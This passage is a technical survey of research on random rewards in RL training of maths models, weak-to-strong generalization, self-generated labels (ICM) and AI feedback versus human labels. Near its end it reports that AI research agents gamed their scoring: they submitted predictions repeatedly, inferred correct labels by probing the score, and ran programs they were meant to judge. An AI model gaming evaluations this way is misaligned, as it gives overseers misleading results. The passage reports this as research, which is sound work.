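The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, proposed clipping as a likely reason why random rewards strengthen a habit, but left the exact mechanism to future work. The revised version, from February 2026, presents clipping as the explanation.

1. A random reward is unrelated to the response, so a token's advantage is zero on average. The upward and downward updates have the same average size, μ.
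2. While the ratio ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, these updates cancel out on average.
3. Above 1.2, clipping blocks the upward updates but not the downward ones, which leaves an average push of −μ. Below 0.8, it blocks only the downward updates, which leaves a push of +μ.

Clipping therefore tends to return a token to its old probability, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can push this token up but never down. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely should gain probability.

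Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in one run and changed the batch sizes in others so that it never applied. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and the use of code did not rise as it had with clipping. Runs varied widely, though, and some improved by chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on the same model. RLOO and REBEL, whose average update under random rewards is zero, left the score roughly unchanged. GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. They also tried GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good options, and it shifted towards whichever option the starting policy was more likely to choose. This supports the claim that GRPO reinforces what a model already tends to do, but the run with the lower score shows that this doesn't always improve mathematics.

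Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) raise the strongest objection in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the experiment several times with Shao and colleagues' settings and found that scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. It made the model's responses more uniform, and they became more varied without it, but scores improved in some runs of both kinds.

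Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than their training runs, because the unclipped part changes direction at random and averages zero. The much smaller correction could still matter more over hundreds of steps if it keeps the same direction.

Neither side has fully explained the gains without clipping. These gains don't contradict the mathematics, because updates that average to zero can still change accuracy on average. For instance, if a model often loses marks for badly formatted answers, a random update that fixes the format may help more than the opposite update hurts.

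### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues argue that the MATH-500 test was in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. They gave the model the first 60% of each question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the questions exactly and answered 2.0% correctly.

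This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't prove that contamination caused the gains. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems such as long chains of fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the model on 700 problems and tested it on 300. Exact answers often had many decimals, so they replaced the usual 0-or-1 reward with one that gave partial credit:

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},1\right)$$

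Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If the correct answer is 10 and the model outputs 10.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.025 for the relative error, so its reward is 0.725.

Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, raising the model's average result above the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined performance.

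The new problems were unfamiliar, but they also differed from MATH-500 in requiring long calculations, using a different reward, and leaving the model much less certain of its next token. Wu and colleagues point out that a typical token had a probability of about 0.5 on the ten-step problems, where clipping gives little help. Random rewards might therefore have failed because the problems were difficult. New word problems as difficult as MATH-500 would better separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity.

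The model may have memorised types of solution as well as individual questions. Shao and colleagues report that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, but stopped using code when they retold the questions as different stories.

### Where the memorised answers come from

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on misleading rewards. On MATH-500, training made the model more confident in the correct answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became less confident in the correct answers and also worse at predicting the text.

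Yan and colleagues traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20, which seem to trigger the recall of stored answers. When they restored part of these layers to its state before training, accuracy on supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, but accuracy on LiveMathBench did not change. A similar test on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reduced accuracy from 39.5% to 2.6%, though on only 38 questions.

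Yan and colleagues called a question "leaked" if it came from a contaminated benchmark and the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. In doing so, they assumed part of their conclusion. They counted MinervaMath as contaminated, but Wu and colleagues had found that the model could complete only one of its 272 questions (0.37%) exactly.

Yan and colleagues chose the leaked MATH-500 questions because the starting model had previously got them wrong, but it answered 78% of them correctly in the layer test. Many of the original mistakes may therefore have come from chance or from the test settings.

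A more selective test suppressed the recall mechanism only when a detector found signs of memorisation. This reversed 19 of the 128 MATH-500 answers that training had corrected and none of the answers on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. So the mechanism matters, but about 85% of the corrected MATH-500 answers stayed correct when it was suppressed. Some of those may rely on memory stored elsewhere in the network, as Yan and colleagues suggest, and others may not rely on memory at all.

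### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. They used random rewards to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model previously trained on a stronger reasoning model's responses. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then training became unstable and the score collapsed. With clipping, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, even though it may have seen the same leaked questions.

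The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated without improving when the model was trained on past AIME problems instead of the easier original set. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B made steady early gains on the same AIME problems.

These results show that contamination is not enough to produce a gain. It may still be necessary, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, according to Chen and colleagues.

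Their mathematical argument also explains less than it seems to. Suppose n of a group's G responses are correct. Chen and colleagues add up how far the rewards of the correct responses are above the group's average. With correct rewards, this useful signal is

$$n\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

They then calculate the expected damage, meaning how much of this signal random rewards destroy:

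$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \text{Var}(\text{damage})=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

Random rewards destroy the whole useful signal on average, however strong the model is. In a group of 16 responses, the useful signal and the expected damage are both 4 when eight responses are correct, and both 3 when 12 are correct. The variance falls from 1 to 0.75 as the number of correct responses rises from eight to 12, which may explain why stronger models train more smoothly, though smoother training does not necessarily mean that the model improves.

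The part of their account about confidence is more promising. Training that favours a model's most common answer to a question will help if, say, 80% of its responses are correct, but will hurt if the most common answer is wrong. This fits the difference between easy and hard problems, but not the runs without clipping, in which scores rose even though responses became more varied.

### Gains on problems nobody had published

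In autumn 2026, Mao, Yu and colleagues tested both contamination and starting strength with newly generated arithmetic word problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released copies from many stages of its training, so they could compare earlier and later versions of the same model.

An early copy of the model hardly improved with either correct or random rewards. The copy from the end of general pre-training started at 2.5%. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added 4.3. The next copy, which had also trained briefly on more carefully selected, task-focused data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

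These gains cannot come from memorised test answers, because the problems were new. But the gains were unreliable, and most of the average gain on that copy came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the 12 copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three copies.

Mao and colleagues then tested whether the gain depends on the quality of the responses, as starting strength would suggest. They trained the last copy from pre-training and the next one on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. Both the responses and the model trained on them affected the gain. When the older copy had written the responses, its score rose by an average of 0.6 points and the newer copy's by 4.5. When the newer copy had written them, the older copy gained an average of 2.9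 points and the newer copy 13.7.

In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens, leaving only an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. The model started at 20.5%, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the instruction was random tokens too, the score never rose above 23%. A model can therefore improve without training on any real questions, provided that the prompt specifies the kind of task.

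The 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, which can only be identified using the correct answers, so it is a possible result rather than an expected one. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to write out its answers more reliably. They propose using random rewards to measure how much a model could gain from further training, and the average over all runs is a better figure for that purpose than the best run.

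### Starting models scored too low

A gain can look large because the starting model's score was measured too low. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers and found that most had underreported the scores of their starting models. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in a better test. Possible causes included unsuitable prompts, poor settings for generating text, and programs that failed to recognise correct answers.

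In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues had measured 64.3% in a standardised test in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Two other projects that used the same model, SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, reported 63.6% and 64.8%.

The prompt alone can make a difference of this size. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 75.4% with a single worked example in the prompt. It also reports that the starting model repeated itself in up to about 20% of its MATH-500 responses, compared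 with about 2% for a small Llama model.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Further training? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, Shao and colleagues | no | 49.4% |
| Qwen's four official examples in the prompt | no | 59.2% |
| Standardised test, Hochlehnert and colleagues | no | 64.3% |
| Response begins with a sentence about Python | no | 64.4% |
| Placeholder text in the prompt | no | about 69% |
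| Random rewards | yes | 70.8% |
| One selected example in the prompt | no | 75.4% |
| Correct rewards | yes | 78.5% |

With a starting score of 64.3%, random rewards would raise the score by 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and correct rewards would raise it by 14.2 instead of 29.1. The gain from random rewards would then be less than half the gain from correct rewards, compared with nearly three quarters in the original figures. The format reward would lower the score by about a point.

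This correction may be too large, because it compares a starting score from one test with final scores from another. Better settings might raise the trained model's score too. To measure the gain properly, researchers would have to test the model before and after training, with the best settings for each version.

Wu and colleagues tested the starting model without its official chat template, the standard text placed around each question. Its score rose sharply, and they concluded that most of the apparent gain from training came from adapting to the template. Random rewards also had little effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version already trained with the template.

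Correct rewards can have the same effect. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that existing base models can solve nearly every MATH-500 problem if they get 1,024 attempts. A higher first-attempt score may therefore mean that training made a model more consistent without enabling it to solve new kinds of problem.

### What this means for safety scores

None of the studies discussed here repeats the random-reward experiment on safety or alignment data, so the mathematical results can't be used to estimate the effect on a safety score. But they suggest how such a score could mislead. Suppose a chatbot already refuses 70% of harmful requests. If training strengthens its most common response, refusals could rise to 90% even with random rewards. Developers who trained it on preference labels and saw the same rise might credit the labels for all of it. If the chatbot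 usually complied with harmful requests before training, the same process could make it less safe.

Developers could check for this by training the same chatbot on random rewards. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends doing so as a standard control, along with testing on several families of models. The random-reward training would serve the same purpose as the zero-reward and random-reward runs on robot data.

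## Weak or self-generated labels that match correct ones

A language model can learn a task almost as well from a weaker model's labels, or from labels it produces itself, as from correct ones. The likely reason, as with random rewards in mathematics, is that the model already has most of the ability it needs, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. There are few clear cases where weak or self-generated labels produce better results than correct ones. In the best-known case, the comparison was with labels from individual human annotators, who make mistakes.

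### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody could test this directly, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The procedure has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
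2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, and this model is the oracle baseline.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

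A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students almost always outperformed their teachers. For the largest students, PGR on the language tasks was often above 0.5. In chess it ranged from about zero to over 0.4, and on the reward-model data it was usually about 0.1.

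An extra term in the training loss helped on the language tasks. It mixes the teacher's label with the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. Suppose the teacher gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and the student gives it 10%. If the student's rounded prediction has a weight of 0.75, the training target is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15, which is close to the student's original prediction. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the extra term raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

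Students can beat their teachers because they don't copy every error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to differences in what teacher and student know. Burns and colleagues found that the gains depend on how hard the teacher's errors are to copy. When they put the teacher's answer in every prompt, which made copying trivial, the average PGR from ordinary training fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

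### How the gap recovered can exceed 1

PGR exceeds 1 whenever the student beats the strong ceiling. The invented accuracies below show several ways this can happen.

| Situation | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student one point above the ceiling | 70% | 81% | 80% | 1.1 |
| The same lead with a better teacher | 78% | 81% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Only the student gets an extra training step | 60% | 72% | 70% | 1.2 |
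| Student and ceiling both get the extra step | 60% | 72% | 76% | 0.75 |

In the first two rows, the student leads by one point, which a single lucky training run could produce. The second lead looks much larger in PGR only because the teacher was already close to the ceiling.

The last two rows resemble a choice that Burns and colleagues faced with the reward-model data. They gave the student an extra round of training on the response text, without the preference labels. Because this also improved models trained on correct labels, they gave the ceiling model the same extra round. PGR still rose by 0.1 to 0.2, though the rise would have looked larger against the old ceiling.

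Results also depend on when training stops. Large students with weak teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the teacher's errors, sometimes well before the end of one pass through the data. Using correct labels to pick the best stopping point raised PGR by about 0.05 on the reward-model data and 0.15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because the method is meant to work without correct labels. Comparing such a student with an oracle that had to train to the end would also be unfair to the oracle. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also advises against training the student for too long.

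Burns and colleagues report near-complete recovery on many language datasets but do not single out any with a PGR above 1. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that student reward models trained with its method, ANCHOR, beat those trained on correct labels when the test and training examples came from the same dataset, but the average lead was only 0.11 points, which is better described as a match.

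On other datasets, the ANCHOR students were 5.45 points behind models trained on correct labels from those datasets. Models trained on correct labels from the original dataset were also 5.22 points behind, so the weak labels account for only about 0.2 points of the gap.

### Labels that a model can predict from one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with the teacher. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a model label the training examples itself. It searches for a set of labels D with a high score

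$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})-I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can predict the label y_i of each example x_i from the other labeled examples. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the examples are four claims: 7 × 8 = 56, 7 × 8 = 54, 6 × 9 = 54 and 6 × 9 = 56.

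- The labels true, false, true, false follow a pattern the model knows, correct arithmetic, so each label is easy to predict from the others. They contain no contradictions and score well.
- The labels true, false, false, true contain no contradictions either, but they follow no obvious pattern, so they are hard to predict.
- Four labels of "true" are easy to predict, but they contradict each other, since 7 × 8 cannot have two different answers.

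Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually.

1. It gives a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. It picks another example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others, and resolves any contradictions. It can also return to an earlier example and change its label.
3. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T). T shrinks during the search, so ICM accepts fewer and fewer bad changes.

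The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels, or put them in its prompt as examples.

They tested ICM on three main tasks with Llama 3 models that had only been pre-trained. In TruthfulQA, the model judges whether answers to questions about common misconceptions are true. In GSM8K, it judges whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. In Alpaca, it chooses the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning, with the reported spread over three runs.

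| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 ± 1.0 | – | 81.9 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.1 ± 0.5 | – | 75.1 ± 0.7 | 77.0 ± 0.8 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 ± 0.6 | 65.2 ± 0.5 | 68.0 ± 0.7 |

ICM roughly matched correct labels on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, scoring 1.1 points lower on each. On Alpaca, it beat human labels by 2.5 points. When guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, it reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% with correct labels and about 60% for human judges.

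Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM had to fail. In it, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model has no way to guess this arbitrary preference, and ICM did no better than chance. The method can bring out only concepts already prominent in the model. They also could not rule out contamination, because Llama's training data is not public.

### A chatbot trained without human labels

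The same team then trained two reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one on ICM-style labels for 5,000 pairs of responses and one on Anthropic's production-quality human labels for the same number. The model trained on human labels was more accurate on average on RewardBench. The team used each reward model to train a chatbot, and the two chatbots scored about the same overall. The chatbot trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

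It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. As in the experiments of Razin and colleagues, a less accurate reward model trained a language model more quickly. Differences in reward variance might explain the speed, but Wen and colleagues do not report them.

The safety result needs some caution because the judge was a reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier account of the project, reported that a chatbot based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly beat its human-supervised counterpart. With the stronger model, the result was a tie.

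### Errors in the labels that count as correct

On Alpaca, ICM beat a baseline trained on human labels. Each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority choice of four people, so the baseline learned from noisier labels than those used to score it.

Errors also occur in test labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets and had people check them. It estimates that at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong on average.

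Such errors can help either the proxy or the oracle, depending on where they are. Suppose a chatbot has to judge whether requests are safe, and annotators wrongly mark all harmless questions about household chemicals, a tenth of the requests, as unsafe. With correct training labels, the oracle judges 95% of requests correctly on every subject. The proxy-trained chatbot never sees the annotators' labels and judges 92% correctly. If the oracle trains on the faulty labels instead, it learns to call every chemical question unsafe but still judges 95% of the other requests correctly.

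| Where the errors are | Oracle's score | Proxy's score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95.0% | 92.0% | oracle, by 3.0 |
| Training labels only | 85.5% | 92.0% | proxy, by 6.5 |
| Training and test labels | 95.5% | 83.6% | oracle, by 11.9 |
| Test labels only | 86.0% | 83.6% | oracle, by 2.4 |

With errors only in the training labels, the oracle-trained chatbot gets every chemical question wrong, so it scores 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. If the test labels contain the same errors, those wrong answers count as right, which raises its score by ten points to 95.5%. The proxy-trained chatbot's correct answers about chemicals then count as wrong, so it scores 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 8% = 83.6%. The ranking reverses between the second and third rows even though neither chatbot has changed.

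Random errors in the test labels do less damage. If a share e of yes/no labels is wrong at random, a chatbot with true accuracy a has an expected score of

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

The expected gap between two chatbots is therefore 1 − 2e times the true gap. At an error rate of 3.3%, a 3-point lead shrinks to 2.8 points, but the same chatbot stays ahead. This fits the 2021 study's finding that correcting the test labels left the relative rankings of models unchanged.

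Alpaca resembles the second row of the table, because individual annotators' mistakes are more common in the training labels than in the majority votes used for testing. GSM8K may resemble the third row. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the intermediate steps to decide which solutions were correct. If it regularly misjudged some kind of step, the training and test labels would share the error, and learning it would raise the oracle's test score.

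### Simpler methods and larger training sets

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, examines which parts of ICM matter, using the same datasets. The simplest method, putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt, recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Fine-tuning on labels produced this way recovered 62% to 96% of the corresponding gap.

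On Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labeled example came within one point of prompting with correct labels. A method can therefore match the oracle there without finding good labels, just as an agent trained on zero rewards can match the oracle on some robot data. GSM8K is a better test because prompting with random labels reached only about 61%, compared with 68% for correct ones. But on both tasks, fine-tuning a model on its own first guesses, with contradictions removed, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels.

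The oracle also had little data. Wen and colleagues used 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per task, but Alpaca and GSM8K have more than ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues used all the examples, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about ten points. Their simple methods improved less, and in most cases not at all.

They did not test ICM on the larger sets, where it might recover less of the gap between the untrained model and correct labels. On GSM8K, the untrained model scored 48%, ICM 77% and correct labels 78%, so ICM recovered about 97% of the gap. If a larger set raised the score with correct labels to 88% and ICM stayed at 77%, ICM would recover only 73%.

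TruthfulQA has a different problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for this dataset uses information from the correct labels. If a question has several wrong answers, the rule requires them all to have the same label, even though they name different things. If one of them is obviously false and the model labels it correctly, the rule leads it to label the others correctly too. Some of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA may come from this use of the correct labels.

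They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and the original settings, its label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

### Whether coherent labels are better than accurate ones

Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's search adds anything, or whether models tolerate a certain number of wrong labels wherever they fall. They added random errors to a set of correct labels until the set was only as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with these labels did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's.

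In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found the same on different tasks. They asked models to answer survey questions as people from a given country or political group would, to pick the response that a certain kind of user would prefer, and to write answers on political topics. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM's labels scored 71.7% on an international survey and 81.9% on an American one, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% for correct labels. Labels as accurate as ICM's but less coherent scored about eight points lower on both surveys.

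These controls are good evidence that the search helps, but they don't show that its labels are better than correct ones. Across six models and four datasets, ICM beat correct labels in only eight of 24 comparisons. ICM also depends on what the model already knows about a group. It didn't significantly improve the score for Nigeria or Russia, and it lowered the score for Brazil. The smallest OLMo model got worse on three of the four datasets.

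The controls seem to conflict with another experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which random errors were the least harmful kind. They trained simple classifiers on a large model's internal activity, using 13,000 labelled examples. The classifiers became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly more accurate when the errors were easy to imitate.

The amount of data may explain the difference. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, but a prompt holds far fewer, so random errors can obscure the task. ICM's errors are also mostly ones the model would have made anyway, so the model loses little by learning them.

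*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why self-generated labels can compete with correct ones. A large model can fit a small set of correct labels exactly and still learn the wrong rule from them. Favouring labels that are likely under the pre-trained model guards against this. In theory, the benefit should be greatest when correct labels are scarce, and Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM matched or beat correct labels on the international survey with only 20 or 30 examples.

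### Data without the convenient features

It is unusually easy to do without labels on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and Alpaca. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that truth is the most prominent feature of such data, that true and false examples are about equally common, and that every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack these properties, and no method did well on all of them.

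Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy when each mathematics problem included a remark that some character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The methods were also asked to label political statements by factual correctness, but nearly all of them produced labels that tracked whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing. Labels based on political leaning can be as coherent as labels based on truth, so a search for coherent labels does not favour the true ones.

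The most safety-relevant test was to tell malicious computer commands from harmless ones. In practice almost all commands are harmless, so the training sets were 99% or 100% harmless. The score was the chance that a method rates a random harmless sequence of commands as safer than a random malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. No method that relied on this training data exceeded 75%. A classifier trained on a different task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 87% with Llama 3.1 70B but 67% with the 8-billion-parameter version.

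Some methods were also overconfident. Given a mixture of mathematics and political value judgements, they were about as confident on the value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues tested a relative of ICM that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, but they did not test ICM, fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. Their warning still applies to those methods, because people would use them where nobody has correct labels and a failure could go unnoticed.

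### AI agents that search for better methods

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to choose the better of two chatbot responses. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

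One of their better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example. Where the teacher seems unreliable, it relies more on the student's predictions. It then trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the student's new predictions to improve the estimates, and repeats the process.

The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the winning method would do on fresh data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set guided their search. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose.

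On mathematics and coding problems, the agents found ways to score well without using the teacher's labels or the student's abilities. They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. A PGR near 1 obtained this way would not be evidence about weak-to-strong training. The researchers therefore kept these two datasets out of the main search and used them to test whether ideas generalized. The best idea worked on both, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

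The researchers also tried the error-estimating idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved accuracy by half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's own preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels, though they suspect a better way of asking for those preferences might have helped.

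## AI feedback that beats human labels on harmlessness tests

In a 2023 experiment, people judged 88% of responses harmless from a chatbot trained on a language model's preferences, compared with 76% from a chatbot trained on human preferences. Human judgement is the supposed ground truth here, so the chatbot trained on human labels is the oracle baseline. It can score lower because annotators disagree and make mistakes, or because they worked under different instructions from the people who judged the final responses. A harmlessness score also doesn't show whether a chatbot handles dangerous requests better or refuses more requests of every kind.

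### A constitution in place of harm labels

Researchers at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless chatbot without asking anyone to label harmful responses. They wrote 16 short principles, such as choosing the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give (Bai, Kadavath et al., *Constitutional AI*, 2022). Training had two stages.

1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticised its own answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, and did this four times. A language model that had only been pre-trained learned to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
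2. The resulting model wrote pairs of responses to such requests. Another language model read a principle and chose the less harmful response in each pair. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the chatbot.

AI labels replaced human labels only for harmlessness, while the oracle baseline learned both helpfulness and harmlessness from human labels. Crowdworkers talked to two chatbots at a time and picked the better response at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The chatbot trained on AI feedback got a significantly higher harmlessness rating than the oracle.

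The oracle had a disadvantage, however. Its harmlessness labels came from an earlier project in which workers chose the more harmless response, which favoured evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the final tests, workers were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that training on the old labels probably made the oracle evasive, which the new judges marked down.

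Another measure supports this. Late in training, the oracle's harmlessness rating fell, but its harmfulness score kept falling too. That score came from a language model trained to predict how harmful people would find a conversation. The oracle's responses had probably become more evasive, which lowered its harmlessness rating without making it more dangerous.

The comparison was also uneven, because only the AI-feedback chatbot went through the rewriting stage. But rewriting can't explain the whole lead, since the chatbot was still more harmful than the oracle after that stage and became less harmful than the oracle only after training on AI feedback.

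AI feedback does have an advantage when instructions change. If a company decides that its chatbot should explain its refusals, it can edit a principle and generate new labels. Human labels reflect the instructions the annotators had at the time, so the company would have to hire people again to replace them.

### A closer comparison, with human judges

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two kinds of label more directly. They started both chatbots from the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, and trained them with the same algorithm. The two reward models learned from the same pairs of responses, but one used the original human labels and the other used labels from PaLM 2 L, a much larger model. They call training with AI labels RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

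People judged the models' responses on three tasks. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the table shows how often they preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. For harmless dialogue, it shows the share of responses they rated harmless, which was 64% for the starting model. The last two columns show how often each reward model's preferences matched held-out human labels.

| Task | Result, AI labels | Result, human labels | Agreement, AI labels | Agreement, human labels |
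|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 88% | 76% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

AI labels matched human labels on the first two tasks and beat them on harmlessness. The 12-point lead was statistically significant and grew to 13 points after a correction for response length. People made the final judgements, so the lead can't be due to bias in an AI judge.

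The reward model trained on AI labels matched human labels less often on every task, but training with it produced a more harmless chatbot. Razin and colleagues similarly found that less accurate reward models sometimes produced better language models. In this case, though, accuracy means agreement with human labels, which are unreliable.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two annotators each choose the better response with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability

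$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

If the two labellers agree on 75% of pairs, a is about 0.85. A perfect labeller would then agree with either of them on only 85% of pairs, and a reward model that agreed with either of them on 70% would be right on about 78%. Lee and colleagues cite agreement of 73% to 77% between people on the summary data, so these numbers are realistic for that task.

Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 L agreed with human choices on 78% of summary pairs, but they measured this only on pairs where the annotators were highly confident. Such pairs are easier, so comparing this figure with the lower rate of agreement between people is biased in the AI's favor.

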